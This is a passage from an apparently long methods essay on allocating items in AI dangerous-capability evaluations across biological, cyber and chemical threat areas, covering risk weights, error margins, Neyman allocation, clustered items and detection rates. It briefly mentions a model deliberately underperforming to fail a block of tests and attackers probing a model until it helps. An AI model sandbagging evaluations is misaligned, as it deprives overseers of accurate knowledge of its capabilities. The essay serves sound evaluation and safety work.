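Even with the floor, biology makes up 74% of the test. When one area's estimated harm is far larger than the rest, allocating items in proportion to risk produces the concentration that an outline is supposed to prevent. Compressing the weights, as rating scales do, would help somewhat. If items were allocated in proportion to the square roots of the weights, the areas would get about 407, 81 and 12 items.

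The problem is using the same number to weight an area in the combined score and to set its share of the test items. Given the estimates, a weight of 96% for biology in the combined score is at least coherent, but the number of items is a separate decision. That number depends on how precise the area's result has to be, and it may be similar for a huge risk and a modest one. If the first 150 biological items make it obvious that a model is over the threshold, the next 330 will not change anyone's decision, while evaluators could learn something new from 60 chemical items.

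### What attackers do and what it costs them

Records of attempted misuse are one source of real figures to replace the invented ones. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) started with such records in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They analysed over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, along with data on ordinary attacks from Google's threat intelligence staff and Mandiant, its incident-response business.

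From these records, the team chose seven typical attacks: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, two common website attacks, and attacks through software flaws still unknown to the software's makers. They picked attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. These criteria correspond roughly to the three factors in the risk weight, but the team applied them by judgement and didn't publish a score for each attack.

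To find the expensive phases, the team next selected 13 very damaging attacks since 2010, such as the WannaCry ransomware and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Ten of Google's offensive security experts each estimated the days of work and direct expenses needed to repeat every phase of two attacks, assuming that a typical Google security expert did the work without AI. The team converted the days to money at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a *bottleneck* if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

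| Phase | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the tools) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

(The paper labels the last column only as *n*, but this is its most likely meaning.)

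Cost shares are a sensible basis for weights within an area because a step's share of an attack's cost is the most a model can save the attacker on that step. If AI made weaponization free, the average attack would cost about 36% less, while making installation free would save only 3%.

However, a designer should average the shares rather than the dollar amounts. Actions on objectives cost $525,000 on average, well over twice as much as weaponization, but almost all of that comes from the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Without SolarWinds, the average drops to $16,500. The average share drops much less, from 17.6% to 11.0%, because each attack counts equally regardless of its cost.

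Finally, Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 unpublished hacking challenges from the company Pattern Labs and ran them on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11. They reported a success rate for each of four skills. If no challenge counts towards two skills, only one set of numbers fits those rates and the totals:

| Skill | Challenges (inferred) | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 16 | 1 (6.25%) |
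| Operational security, such as avoiding detection | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| Developing malware | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Gathering information | 9 | 1 (11.1%) |

The model is long out of date, so the success rates matter less now than the allocation. Information gathering has 18% of the challenges, close to reconnaissance's 19% of the cost. The other skills are harder to match with phases. Malware development has 20% of the challenges, while weaponization has 36% of the cost, but some of the work on exploiting vulnerabilities probably belongs to weaponization too. Operational security has 30% of the challenges and isn't a phase in the cost survey. The survey helped the team decide which skills to include, but there is no rule for converting a phase's cost into a number of challenges. The team also lists weights for attack techniques as part of the benchmark, based on how common the techniques are in real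 attacks, but the published results are plain success rates.

Records of misuse are a biased source of weights because they include only people who tried to use AI and whom Google noticed. If current models are useless for some step, attackers will soon stop asking for help with it, and the step will look unimportant in the data even though the next model may make a difference there. The cost survey corrects for some of this bias because it covered work done without AI. It also led the team to skills they thought most cyber evaluations neglected, such as reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access to a system.

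### Linking test scores to damage

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and their co-authors tried to estimate every factor in the risk weight. Their paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success to give an expected annual loss in dollars. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), covers the general method.

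The team first used crime statistics, case studies and expert review to estimate this loss in a world without useful AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each factor, the estimators considered five tasks of increasing difficulty.

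These estimates don't depend on what the next model can do, so the designer can set weights without knowing the test results in advance. The estimates provide a weight for each level of ability, and the designer can look up the weight for the level at which a decision would change.

The chance of success is itself a product, because the attacker has to complete every step. Suppose an attack has three steps, with success rates of 90%, 90% and 10%. The whole attack then succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1% of the time. A model that makes the first step certain raises this to 9%, while one that raises the success rate of the last step from 10% to 20% doubles it. A step that attackers nearly always complete therefore needs few items, even if it takes up much of their time. Murray and colleagues used a similar rule to reduce their experts' workload. They didn't ask for new estimates of any step whose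 chance of success was already at least 85%.

This reasoning can conflict with the DeepMind cost shares. A slow but reliable step has a large cost share, but its success rate can hardly rise. It still belongs in the test because automating it lets the attacker make more attempts. A designer who uses only one method will miss some of the steps where AI matters.

In the models, attackers' use of the best AI of autumn 2025 raised the risk above the baseline for seven of the nine attacks. Amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause, so a weight that left out new attackers or larger damages would be wrong in some cases. Judging by the models, the attack steps AI appears to help with most are initial access, running malicious code, and the final act of damage, though this varies a lot between attacks.

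These results are multiples of the baseline, but a risk weight should measure added harm, so using the results directly in a test plan would be a mistake. For example, a tenfold increase in a $1 million problem adds $9 million in harm, while a 20% increase in a $1 billion problem adds $200 million.

The estimated risk from two attacks, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, fell with the AI of autumn 2025. Applied literally, the formula would give state espionage a negative number of items. Murray and colleagues think the decrease comes partly from an assumption that AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, and partly from the shape of the estimated ranges. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a small chance of very high values that pulled up the average. The ranges with AI tended to be narrower and more symmetrical, which lowered the average even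 where nobody had a good reason to expect less harm.

Neither benchmark includes social engineering (tricking people rather than machines), so the team had to assume that skill at hacking puzzles is some indication of skill at phishing. The benchmarks therefore barely test phishing, the attack with the largest estimated increase. Murray and colleagues suggest that evaluators build new tests where those tests would most reduce the uncertainty about risk. By that standard, phishing deserves more items partly because its weight is so poorly supported.

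### Estimates that differ by a factor of 100

Such numbers may be unreliable. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached, nine agreed to take part, and they worked through only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each had to make 50 estimates with ranges, discuss them with the others and revise them. One expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same figure for every level of AI ability.

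For the other eight models, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different experts. On the one model that both humans and Claude estimated, their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but Claude's figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound when factors are multiplied. If three factors are each 70% lower, their product is 0.3³ = 2.7% of the original, or about 37 times smaller. The human and Claude estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

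The same arithmetic applies to any risk weight. Suppose an expert estimates each of the three factors and is 90% confident that each estimate is within a factor of ten of the true value. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product extends by a factor of 10^√3, or about 54, in each direction. The ratio between two areas involves six uncertain factors, so its range extends by a factor of 10^√6, or about 280, in each direction. In the 500-item example, biology has 25 times the weight of cyber, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 7,000, so the designer couldn't be confident that biology is the larger risk.

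For cyber, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. As a lower bound, they use the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of their estimate. Most of their other inputs are their own guesses, which they describe as illustrations. For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too weak to support a numerical estimate.

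That conclusion is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to allocate a whole test by expected harm, since biology is likely to dominate the calculation. The usual reply to such uncertainty is that a rough number is better than a hidden one. This is right as far as it goes, because experts who publish their estimates can at least find out which factor they disagree about. But the designer still has to show how much the allocation depends on the estimate. The table repeats the 500-item example, with the floor of 60, for different biological weights:

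| Biological weight | Biological items | Cyber items | Chemical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 123 | 312 | 65 |
| 500 | 287 | 151 | 62 |
| 5,000 | 368 | 72 | 60 |
| 50,000 | 379 | 61 | 60 |

If the original estimate of 5,000 is ten times too low, correcting it moves only 11 items, but if it is 100 times too high, correcting it moves 245, almost half the test. The designer should therefore spend less time debating whether a biological attack could be worse than estimated and more time debating whether the estimate could be far too high.

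Suppose one expert gives biology a weight of 50 and another gives it 50,000. If the designer averages their weights, biology gets about 377 items, almost exactly what the more worried expert would choose. If the designer instead works out the allocation under each view and averages the item counts, biology gets 251 and cyber 186. The second method is better for this purpose because biology still gets half the test, and there are enough cyber items to be useful if the less worried expert is right.

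Estimates are also more useful for comparing threats within an area than between areas. If the figure for total cybercrime is five times too high, every cyber weight that depends on it is too high by the same factor. The shares of phishing and ransomware within cyber stay the same, but their weights are too high relative to biology. Similarly, restrictions on who can use a model, such as customer vetting, change the allocation only if they keep out some kinds of attackers better than others.

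Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions but consider them suitable for setting priorities. A reasonable compromise is to use models like theirs to allocate items within the cyber area, and to allocate items between areas by an openly stated judgement, with a generous minimum for each area.

### Attackers who change their plans

All these weights describe what attackers do now, or would do with a better model. But developers use test results to decide where to put safeguards, and attackers can respond by moving to whatever the developers didn't test. They can find these gaps without seeing the test plan by trying different requests until the model helps.

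In the example, the cyber area has 1,000 attempts a year and a weight of 200. If 750 of those attempts exploit software flaws and 250 use phishing, and a model helps equally with both, the weights are 150 and 50. A designer who drops phishing because it is the smaller part will find only the model's help with software flaws, and the developer will block that help. If all the attackers then switch to phishing, its weight rises to 200, so the total harm is unchanged and the test no longer detects any of it.

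Real attackers' skills, tools and habits make switching harder, but they do adapt. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data but now increasingly only steals it. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise expect attackers to adjust as AI changes the costs of each phase. Neither team modelled how attackers would respond to a developer's tests and safeguards, so we can't tell from their work how large the effect is.

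A designer can reduce the problem by grouping different routes to the same goal. The group's weight then depends on the total harm across its routes, and each route gets a minimum weight, however rarely attackers use it today. In the example, phishing and software flaws would share the weight of 200, and neither could drop out of the test.

Substitution between threat areas is a weak argument for floors. A ransomware gang wants money and has no use for nerve gas. A group that wants to kill many people might well switch from biological to chemical weapons, but in the 500-item example this would raise chemical attempts only from 2 to 2.5 a year and the weight from 4 to 5, which is too small an increase to justify 60 items. The floor for chemical weapons has to rest on the possibility that the estimate of 4 is badly wrong.

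Floors don't help when attackers invent something that isn't in the outline, or when a group attempts something for the first time because it couldn't do it before. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. The baseline number of attempts is zero, so there is no historical rate to multiply, and someone has to guess the number of attempts.

The remaining option is to revise the weights regularly. Nursing changes slowly enough that NCSBN can keep the same percentages in test plans three years apart, but AI models' cyber capabilities change too quickly for evaluators to do the same. In October 2025, SaferAI's team treated a score of 55% on Cybench as the state of the art and a perfect score as a hypothetical future. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had excluded Cybench from their indicators because models were already solving about 93%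 of it.

Reviewing the weights once a year would be too slow at that rate. It would be better to review them whenever a new model does much better on some part of the test, a real attack takes an unexpected route, or a developer adds a safeguard that could push attackers elsewhere. After each revision, the evaluators should also recalculate the previous model's score with the new weights, which requires only the old item results. Otherwise, a change in the weights could easily be mistaken for a change in the models.

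## How many items each area needs

In the 500-item example, the biological, cyber and chemical areas get 480, 19 and 0 items in strict proportion to risk, or 368, 72 and 60 with a floor. To choose between these splits, the designer has to know how evaluators will use the results. If they will combine everything into one total, only the precision of that total matters. If each area has its own threshold, each needs enough items for evaluators to judge whether the model has crossed it, and extra biological items don't help them judge cyber.

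### One total or separate verdicts

Ackerman and colleagues imagine two models that take a test of 100 questions, divided into ten portfolios of ten. Each portfolio measures a different aspect of risk, such as accuracy, novelty or potential damage. The first model answers four questions correctly in every portfolio, for a total of 40. The second answers every question correctly in five portfolios and none in the other five, which include potential damage and uplift. Its total of 50 still makes it look more dangerous than the first.

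The decision rule determines which model causes alarm (the thresholds here are invented):

| Rule for raising the alarm | Model with 4 of 10 everywhere | Model with 10 of 10 in five, 0 in five |
|---|---|---|
| Total of at least 45% | no | yes |
| At least 80% in any portfolio | no | yes |
| At least 30% in every portfolio | yes | no |

Requiring a pass in every portfolio makes sense if the portfolios represent steps of one attack and the attacker can't manage any of the steps without help. Requiring a pass in any one portfolio suits separate dangers, which is what threat areas usually are. The total score fits neither case well. A model that correctly answered every question in one portfolio and two in each of the others would score only 28% overall, which would hide its mastery of one area.

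Reaching a separate verdict on each portfolio takes more items, however. Ten questions are enough to distinguish the second model's strong portfolios from its weak ones, since ten out of ten is hard to reconcile with a true pass rate below 69%. But four out of ten is compatible with any true rate from about 12% to 74%, so the first model's results can't show whether it is above the 30% threshold in any particular portfolio.

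More verdicts also mean more chances for error. If each verdict has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with three areas and 40% with ten. A designer with three areas can bring the overall chance back to about 5% by requiring stronger evidence in each area, but this takes roughly 50% more items for the same margins. It may be better to accept some false alarms if they only lead to another week of testing.

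### How precise a score is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of items that someone could have written. The question is then how far the score on the sample is likely to be from the score on the whole pool. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent items, the *standard error* of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

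and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that in each direction. With 100 items and a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 5 percentage points, so the margin is about ±10 points. A score of 50% gives the widest margin, which makes it a sensible assumption before anyone has run the test.

For the 500-item example, the margins in percentage points are:

| Items (biological, cyber, chemical) | Biological | Cyber | Chemical |
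|---|---|---|---|
| 480, 19, 0 | ±4.5 | ±22 | no estimate |
| 368, 72, 60 | ±5 | ±12 | ±13 |
| 167, 167, 166 | ±8 | ±8 | ±8 |

With 19 cyber items, a score of 50% could mean anything from 28% to 72%, a range too wide to show whether the model has crossed most thresholds. The floor takes 112 items from biology, which widens biology's margin by only about 0.6 points, and gives 53 to cyber, which almost halves cyber's margin. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, an area needs four times as many items to halve it, so adding items helps most in areas that have few.

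The designer can also choose the margin first and calculate the number of items as about 0.96 divided by the square of the margin. A margin of ±10 points requires 96 items, ±5 requires 384, and ±3 requires about 1,070. A floor of 60 is therefore enough for an area where the designer expects the model to be far above or far below the threshold, but not for one where the designer expects it to be close.

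With 96 items, an evaluation would still often fail to show that a model is above the threshold when its true pass rate is 10 points higher. About half the time, the sample score would be below the true rate, and the confidence interval would then include the threshold. An area needs about 195 items for an 80% chance of showing that a model with a true rate of 60% is above a threshold of 50%.

Detecting a slight improvement from one model to the next takes even more items. In Miller's worked example, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 questions, even when both models get the same questions and are compared question by question. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance (the square of the standard error) of the difference. Miller assumes a reduction of only a third, which doesn't follow from the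 paper's own formula. If the variance is halved, the same example needs about 730 questions.

All these margins account only for random sampling error. Designers write items to fill a content outline instead of drawing them at random from a pool, so the true uncertainty is larger, and even a precise score is a poor guide to the threat if the items don't represent it.

### When the model passes nothing

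If the model fails all 19 cyber items, the standard error formula gives √(0 × 1/19) = 0, as if the evaluators were certain that the model could never pass such an item.

A better approach is to find the pass rates that would make 19 straight failures unlikely. If the true pass rate is *p* and the results are independent, the chance of failing all *n* items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because ln 0.05 is about −3.

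| Items, all failed | Upper bound on the true pass rate |
|---|---|
| 19 | 14.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 480 | 0.6% |

According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 clean trials to show that a rate is below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports such a result well. It found no false positives among 20 components. It gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false positive rate, compares this with a tolerance of 20% set in advance, and explicitly does not claim that false positives never happen.

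With the minimum of 60 items, evaluators could show that a model passes fewer than 5% of chemical items, but not that it passes fewer than 1%. Whether 5% is reassuring depends on how an attacker would use the model. An attacker who can recognise a good answer and try many times may need only one success, while one who has to act on the first answer needs a much higher success rate.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how often tests that count harmful outputs will miss rare ones. One of these tests is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that produces a harmful output once in 100 prompts would produce none on AdvBench only 0.5% of the time. That figure rises to 59% for a rate of one in 1,000 and 95% for one in 10,000. Kaur, who works for the research arm of a security firm, had to assume the harm rates, but the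 conclusion that 520 prompts are plenty for common harms and far too few for rare ones doesn't depend on the exact figures.

Evaluators can also use a stronger testing procedure instead of adding items. Suppose a procedure would succeed in eliciting harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails on a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. In Kaur's illustration, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless responses to lower the odds as much, if a dangerous model produced harm once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000. To support the 90% figure, evaluators have to try the procedure on a model that they already know has the capability. Kaur found that developers almost never report this success rate.

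An expert who tries 100 prompts in a row, adapting each to the last response, has run one trial of the procedure. If evaluators counted each prompt as a trial, they would claim an upper bound of about 3% after running only one.

### Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation

Statisticians have a standard answer for how to divide a sample between groups, but it applies to only one version of the question.

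*Proportional allocation* gives each area a share of items equal to its weight. The plain percentage of items passed is then also the weighted total, which makes the result easy to explain. *Equal allocation* gives every area the same number and makes the area scores about equally precise. *Neyman allocation*, which *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) traces to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives each area items in proportion to

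weight × spread

where the spread is the standard deviation of the results within the area. For items that a model either passes or fails, the spread is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), or 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.3 at 10% or 90%. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains, this division minimises the variance of the overall average for a fixed number of items. An area where the model passes nearly everything gets fewer items because their results are easy to predict.

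When items take more time or money in some areas than in others, the designer makes the number of items in each area proportional to its weight times its spread, divided by the square root of the time or money each item takes. If two areas are otherwise alike, but an item takes one hour of expert time in the first and 40 hours in the second, the second area gets about a sixth as many items (√40 ≈ 6.3) but still uses about six times as many hours.

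Consider three areas with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, where the designer expects pass rates of 90%, 50% and 50%. (These weights are much less extreme than those in the earlier example, to make the differences visible.) The table adds a fourth option that gives all three areas the same margin:

| Method | Items in A, B, C | Margin of weighted total | Margins of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 300, 150, 50 | ±3.4 | ±3.4, ±8.0, ±13.9 |
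| Equal | 167, 167, 166 | ±3.6 | ±4.6, ±7.6, ±7.6 |
| Neyman | 237, 197, 66 | ±3.3 | ±3.8, ±7.0, ±12.1 |
| Equal margins | 76, 212, 212 | ±4.6 | ±6.7, ±6.7, ±6.7 |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise total, but its advantage over equal allocation is only 0.3 points. The margin for area C varies much more, from ±6.7 to ±13.9. With Neyman allocation, a designer who wants a separate verdict for each area would give up a lot of precision in C for a small gain in the total.

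The gains are modest on real data as well. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped the questions of a general-knowledge benchmark by how uncertain a smaller model was about them, then estimated a larger model's score from a sample. Equal and proportional allocation each reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with ignoring the groups, and an approximate form of Neyman allocation reduced it by about 16%. The 16% reduction is equivalent to having about 20% more items, which helps when an expert has to grade each answer.

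Neyman allocation still needs the floor. If the designer expected a 50% pass rate in all three areas of the 500-item example, the spreads would be equal and the method would reproduce the strict proportional split of 480, 19 and 0. That split is right for estimating the weighted total, but it can't support a verdict on chemical weapons.

The rule also requires the designer to know the spreads before testing. For this reason, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes the exact version as impossible to implement directly. The usual solution is a pilot. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, proposes running each question a few times, estimating its spread, and using the estimates to distribute the rest of the budget. But these estimates can be wrong. If the model would pass 20% of the items in an area, it will fail all five items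 in a five-item pilot about a third of the time. The estimated spread is then zero, so the rule gives that area no further items. According to *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026), the work on TS-Neyman found that such rules failed severely when they relied on sparse pilots.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) guards against this by keeping the estimated spread above zero and giving every group a minimum number of items. So even a designer who cares only about the total has a reason to set a minimum for each area.

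When each area has its own threshold, a pilot is more useful for finding close calls than for estimating spreads. If the model passes 28 of the first 30 items in an area with a 50% threshold, the verdict is clear and the remaining items can go to other areas, but if it passes only 16, the area should keep them. The designer has to write this stopping rule in advance, because otherwise evaluators could keep adding items until they get the verdict they want.

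### Related items count for less

All the margins so far assume independent items. Ackerman and colleagues warned that 10 or 20 prompts may depend on the same underlying skill, and the effect on precision is easy to calculate. If each task has *m* prompts, and the results of prompts on the same task have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

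The effective number of prompts is the actual number divided by the design effect. With ten prompts per task and a correlation of 0.5 between prompts on the same task, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. An area with 300 prompts on 30 tasks therefore gives only about as much precision as 55 independent items. At a score of 50%, its margin of error is ±13 points, compared with ±6 for 300 independent items.

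Writing more prompts for the same tasks hardly helps. Doubling the number to 600 would raise the effective number only from 55 to 57, and no number of prompts could take it above 60. More tasks help a great deal:

| Tasks | Prompts per task | Total prompts | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 57 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 100 |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | 200 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

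The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but related questions can greatly increase the standard error in practice. Miller calculated standard errors on three real benchmarks, with and without allowing for related questions. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, allowing for them made the standard error about three times as large, so the questions were worth roughly 1,000 independent ones. The standard error was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which poses 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the effect varies this much, designers should estimate the correlation from their own results instead of applying a standard correction.

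Running the same item repeatedly is another form of clustering. Suppose the evaluators run each of the 19 cyber items ten times, which gives 190 results. Under Miller's example assumption that item difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, the correlation between runs of the same item is one third. The 190 results then give about as much precision as 48 items run once, and even unlimited runs would give no more than 57 items would. Repeated runs are an easy way to make a small area's score more precise, but they don't measure skills that the 19 items don't test.

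Readers of a published score can make these corrections only if the developer reports what it counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four problematic cases among 328 prompts. The evaluators scored five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the four cases were prompts, not responses. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that could produce a bad response (0.3% to 3.1%, with 95% confidence), but not how often a user would see one.

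### How testing effort affects detection

The calculations so far concern a single model. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, ask how testing effort affects the chance that evaluators notice when steadily improving models cross a threshold. Their mathematical model makes four main assumptions:

- Danger lies on a single scale, and each test targets some level on it.
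- Tests at each level have a *sensitivity*, which is the rate at which they reveal that a model has reached that level. Better or more numerous tests raise it.
- Evaluators take the highest level that any test detects as their estimate of how dangerous the model is.
- Tests never give false alarms, so any test for a level above the model's true level fails.

If *r*(*u*) is the sensitivity at level *u*, the threshold is at level *T*, and the model's true level is *y*, the chance of detecting that it has crossed the threshold is

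1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *T* to *y*.

When the sensitivity is constant, this is 1 − exp(−*r*(*y* − *T*)). Only the tests between the threshold and the model's true level matter, because tests below the threshold can't show that the model has crossed it, and the model fails the tests above its true level.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. They compare strong tests with tests a quarter as sensitive, first with constant sensitivity across the whole scale and then with testing that almost stops at level 6. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6, reproduce their results and give these chances of still not having detected the crossing when models reach level 10:

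| | Tests across the whole scale | Tests that almost stop at level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong tests | almost 0% | 9% |
| Weak tests | 8% | 41% |

Weak tests that cover the whole scale do about as well as strong tests that stop just above the threshold. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold above the point where testing drops off, the chance of missing the crossing rose above 80% for both. With tests across the whole scale, evaluators detect the crossing after models have advanced an average of 0.5 levels if the tests are strong and 1.5 levels if they are weak.

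Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the level of danger that models have reached so far and tests for more severe dangers. If every test were just above the threshold, evaluators would see no sign of danger until models were already over it, and developers would have no time to prepare safeguards. Evaluators who concentrate on the current level fall behind when progress speeds up.

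The paper doesn't divide effort between threat areas, but its formula suggests a way to do so. Suppose 60 items in any area leave a 10% chance of missing a crossing. Under the formula, each further 60 items divide that chance by ten, so 120 items leave a 1% chance. The designer wants to minimise the total expected harm from missed crossings, which is the sum of each area's weight times its chance of a miss. At the best split, one more item would prevent the same expected harm in every area, which happens when weight times chance of a miss is equal across areas. An area with ten times the weight of another therefore needs only 60 more items.

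For the 500-item example, this gives roughly 255 biological items, 175 cyber and 70 chemical. This split depends much less on the weights than proportional allocation does, so errors in the weights matter less. If the biological weight were 100 times too high, correcting it would move about 80 items, compared with 245 under the proportional method with a floor. The 60-item figure is invented, and areas where capabilities are harder to detect would need more than that.

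This is a reason to prefer a fairly even split, not a formula to apply literally. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They also found it hard to infer how sensitive published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, were from the results. Real dangers don't lie on one scale, and a model that deliberately underperforms could fail a whole block of tests at once. Related items cause a milder version of the same problem, because the second set of 60 would cut the chance of a miss by much less than the first.

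### Whether one area can stand in for another

A designer could use far fewer items if a model's biology score reliably predicted its cyber score. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped by the concept each was supposed to measure. After removing eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings, they checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in a similar order.

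Benchmarks of general capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, mostly correlated with each other. A reasoning benchmark often correlated with a knowledge benchmark about as strongly as with another reasoning benchmark, so the two labels may not describe separate abilities. Benchmarks of safety behaviour correlated much less. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept like bias may cover several traits that don't correlate.

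The agreement on general capabilities is the more relevant finding for dangerous-capability testing, and it gives some reason to expect that a broadly stronger model will be stronger in several threat areas. But none of the study's eleven concepts is a threat area, and every task was a single exchange with the model. Matching rankings also don't show whether a model passes a threshold in both areas. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% in biology and 20%, 30% and 40% in cyber. The rankings agree perfectly, but if the threshold is 50% in both areas, all three models are above it in biology and below it in cyber. Scores in one area may help evaluators choose which models to test more thoroughly in another, but they can't replace the second area's items.

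Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format (such as multiple choice, or free text graded by another AI model) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. A designer who tests biology with multiple-choice questions and cyber with AI-graded answers may therefore mistake a difference between formats for a difference between threats.

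In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether a single safety score measures any one thing by auditing HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five datasets into one number. Four of the datasets could plausibly measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of these, the models' average pass rates were 92% to 94%, which left little room to distinguish one model from another. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, still separated the models. Because HarmBench is one of five datasets, a 20-point difference on it changes the overall score by just four points.

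Stewart and colleagues then tested whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse. They took the results of 81 models on 398 items, hid a fifth of the results, and tried to predict them from the rest. Giving each model several refusal scores predicted the hidden results better than giving it one, which suggests that a single tendency doesn't explain everything. The best single-score version had a prediction error of 0.322. Using separate scores for direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258. Using seven scores, one for each kind of harm, did only slightly better, at 0.255.

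Copyright differed most from the rest, probably because a model can reproduce a protected text only if it memorised that text in training. Copyright accounts for 100 of HarmBench's 398 items, and so a quarter of the score, while chemical and biological harm together have 56. Even without the copyright items, two scores predicted the remaining results somewhat better than one, so the other items didn't form a single scale either.

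The single score also distorted comparisons between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on their overall tendency to refuse, the two groups still differed on 13 items. When they matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, the groups differed on only one. This suggests that much of the apparent difference came from combining different kinds of requests into one score, although the audit couldn't rule out real differences between the developers in particular areas.

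HarmBench measures refusals, so the audit can't establish that dangerous capabilities divide up in the same way. Excluding copyright, the correlations between kinds of harm were mostly between 0.65 and 0.85, so a score on one kind is informative about another but can't replace it. Separate scores are therefore more meaningful, but they need more items than HarmBench has. Even if the items are independent, a 50% pass rate has a margin of error of ±13 points on the 56 chemical and biological items and ±21 points on the 22 general harm items.

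## Spreading items across levels of difficulty

An area can have plenty of items and still not show whether a model has reached the threshold. Suppose a model passes all 60 items in the chemical area. If these are undergraduate questions and the threshold concerns the work of an experienced chemist, evaluators learn only that the model knows as much as an undergraduate. If the items are far harder than the threshold and the model fails all 60, it could still be above or below the threshold. In both cases, adding hundreds of items of the same difficulty would hardly help.

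An item is *saturated* when nearly all current models pass it, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers also apply the word to whole benchmarks. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated once a model reaches 80% accuracy, and found that 27 of the 52 it examined had passed that point. This cut-off is convenient but crude, because the unsolved fifth of a benchmark may contain the items that matter most. A benchmark stuck at 60% may also have nothing left to measure, if the other 40% of its items have wrong answer keys.

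### How much one item reveals

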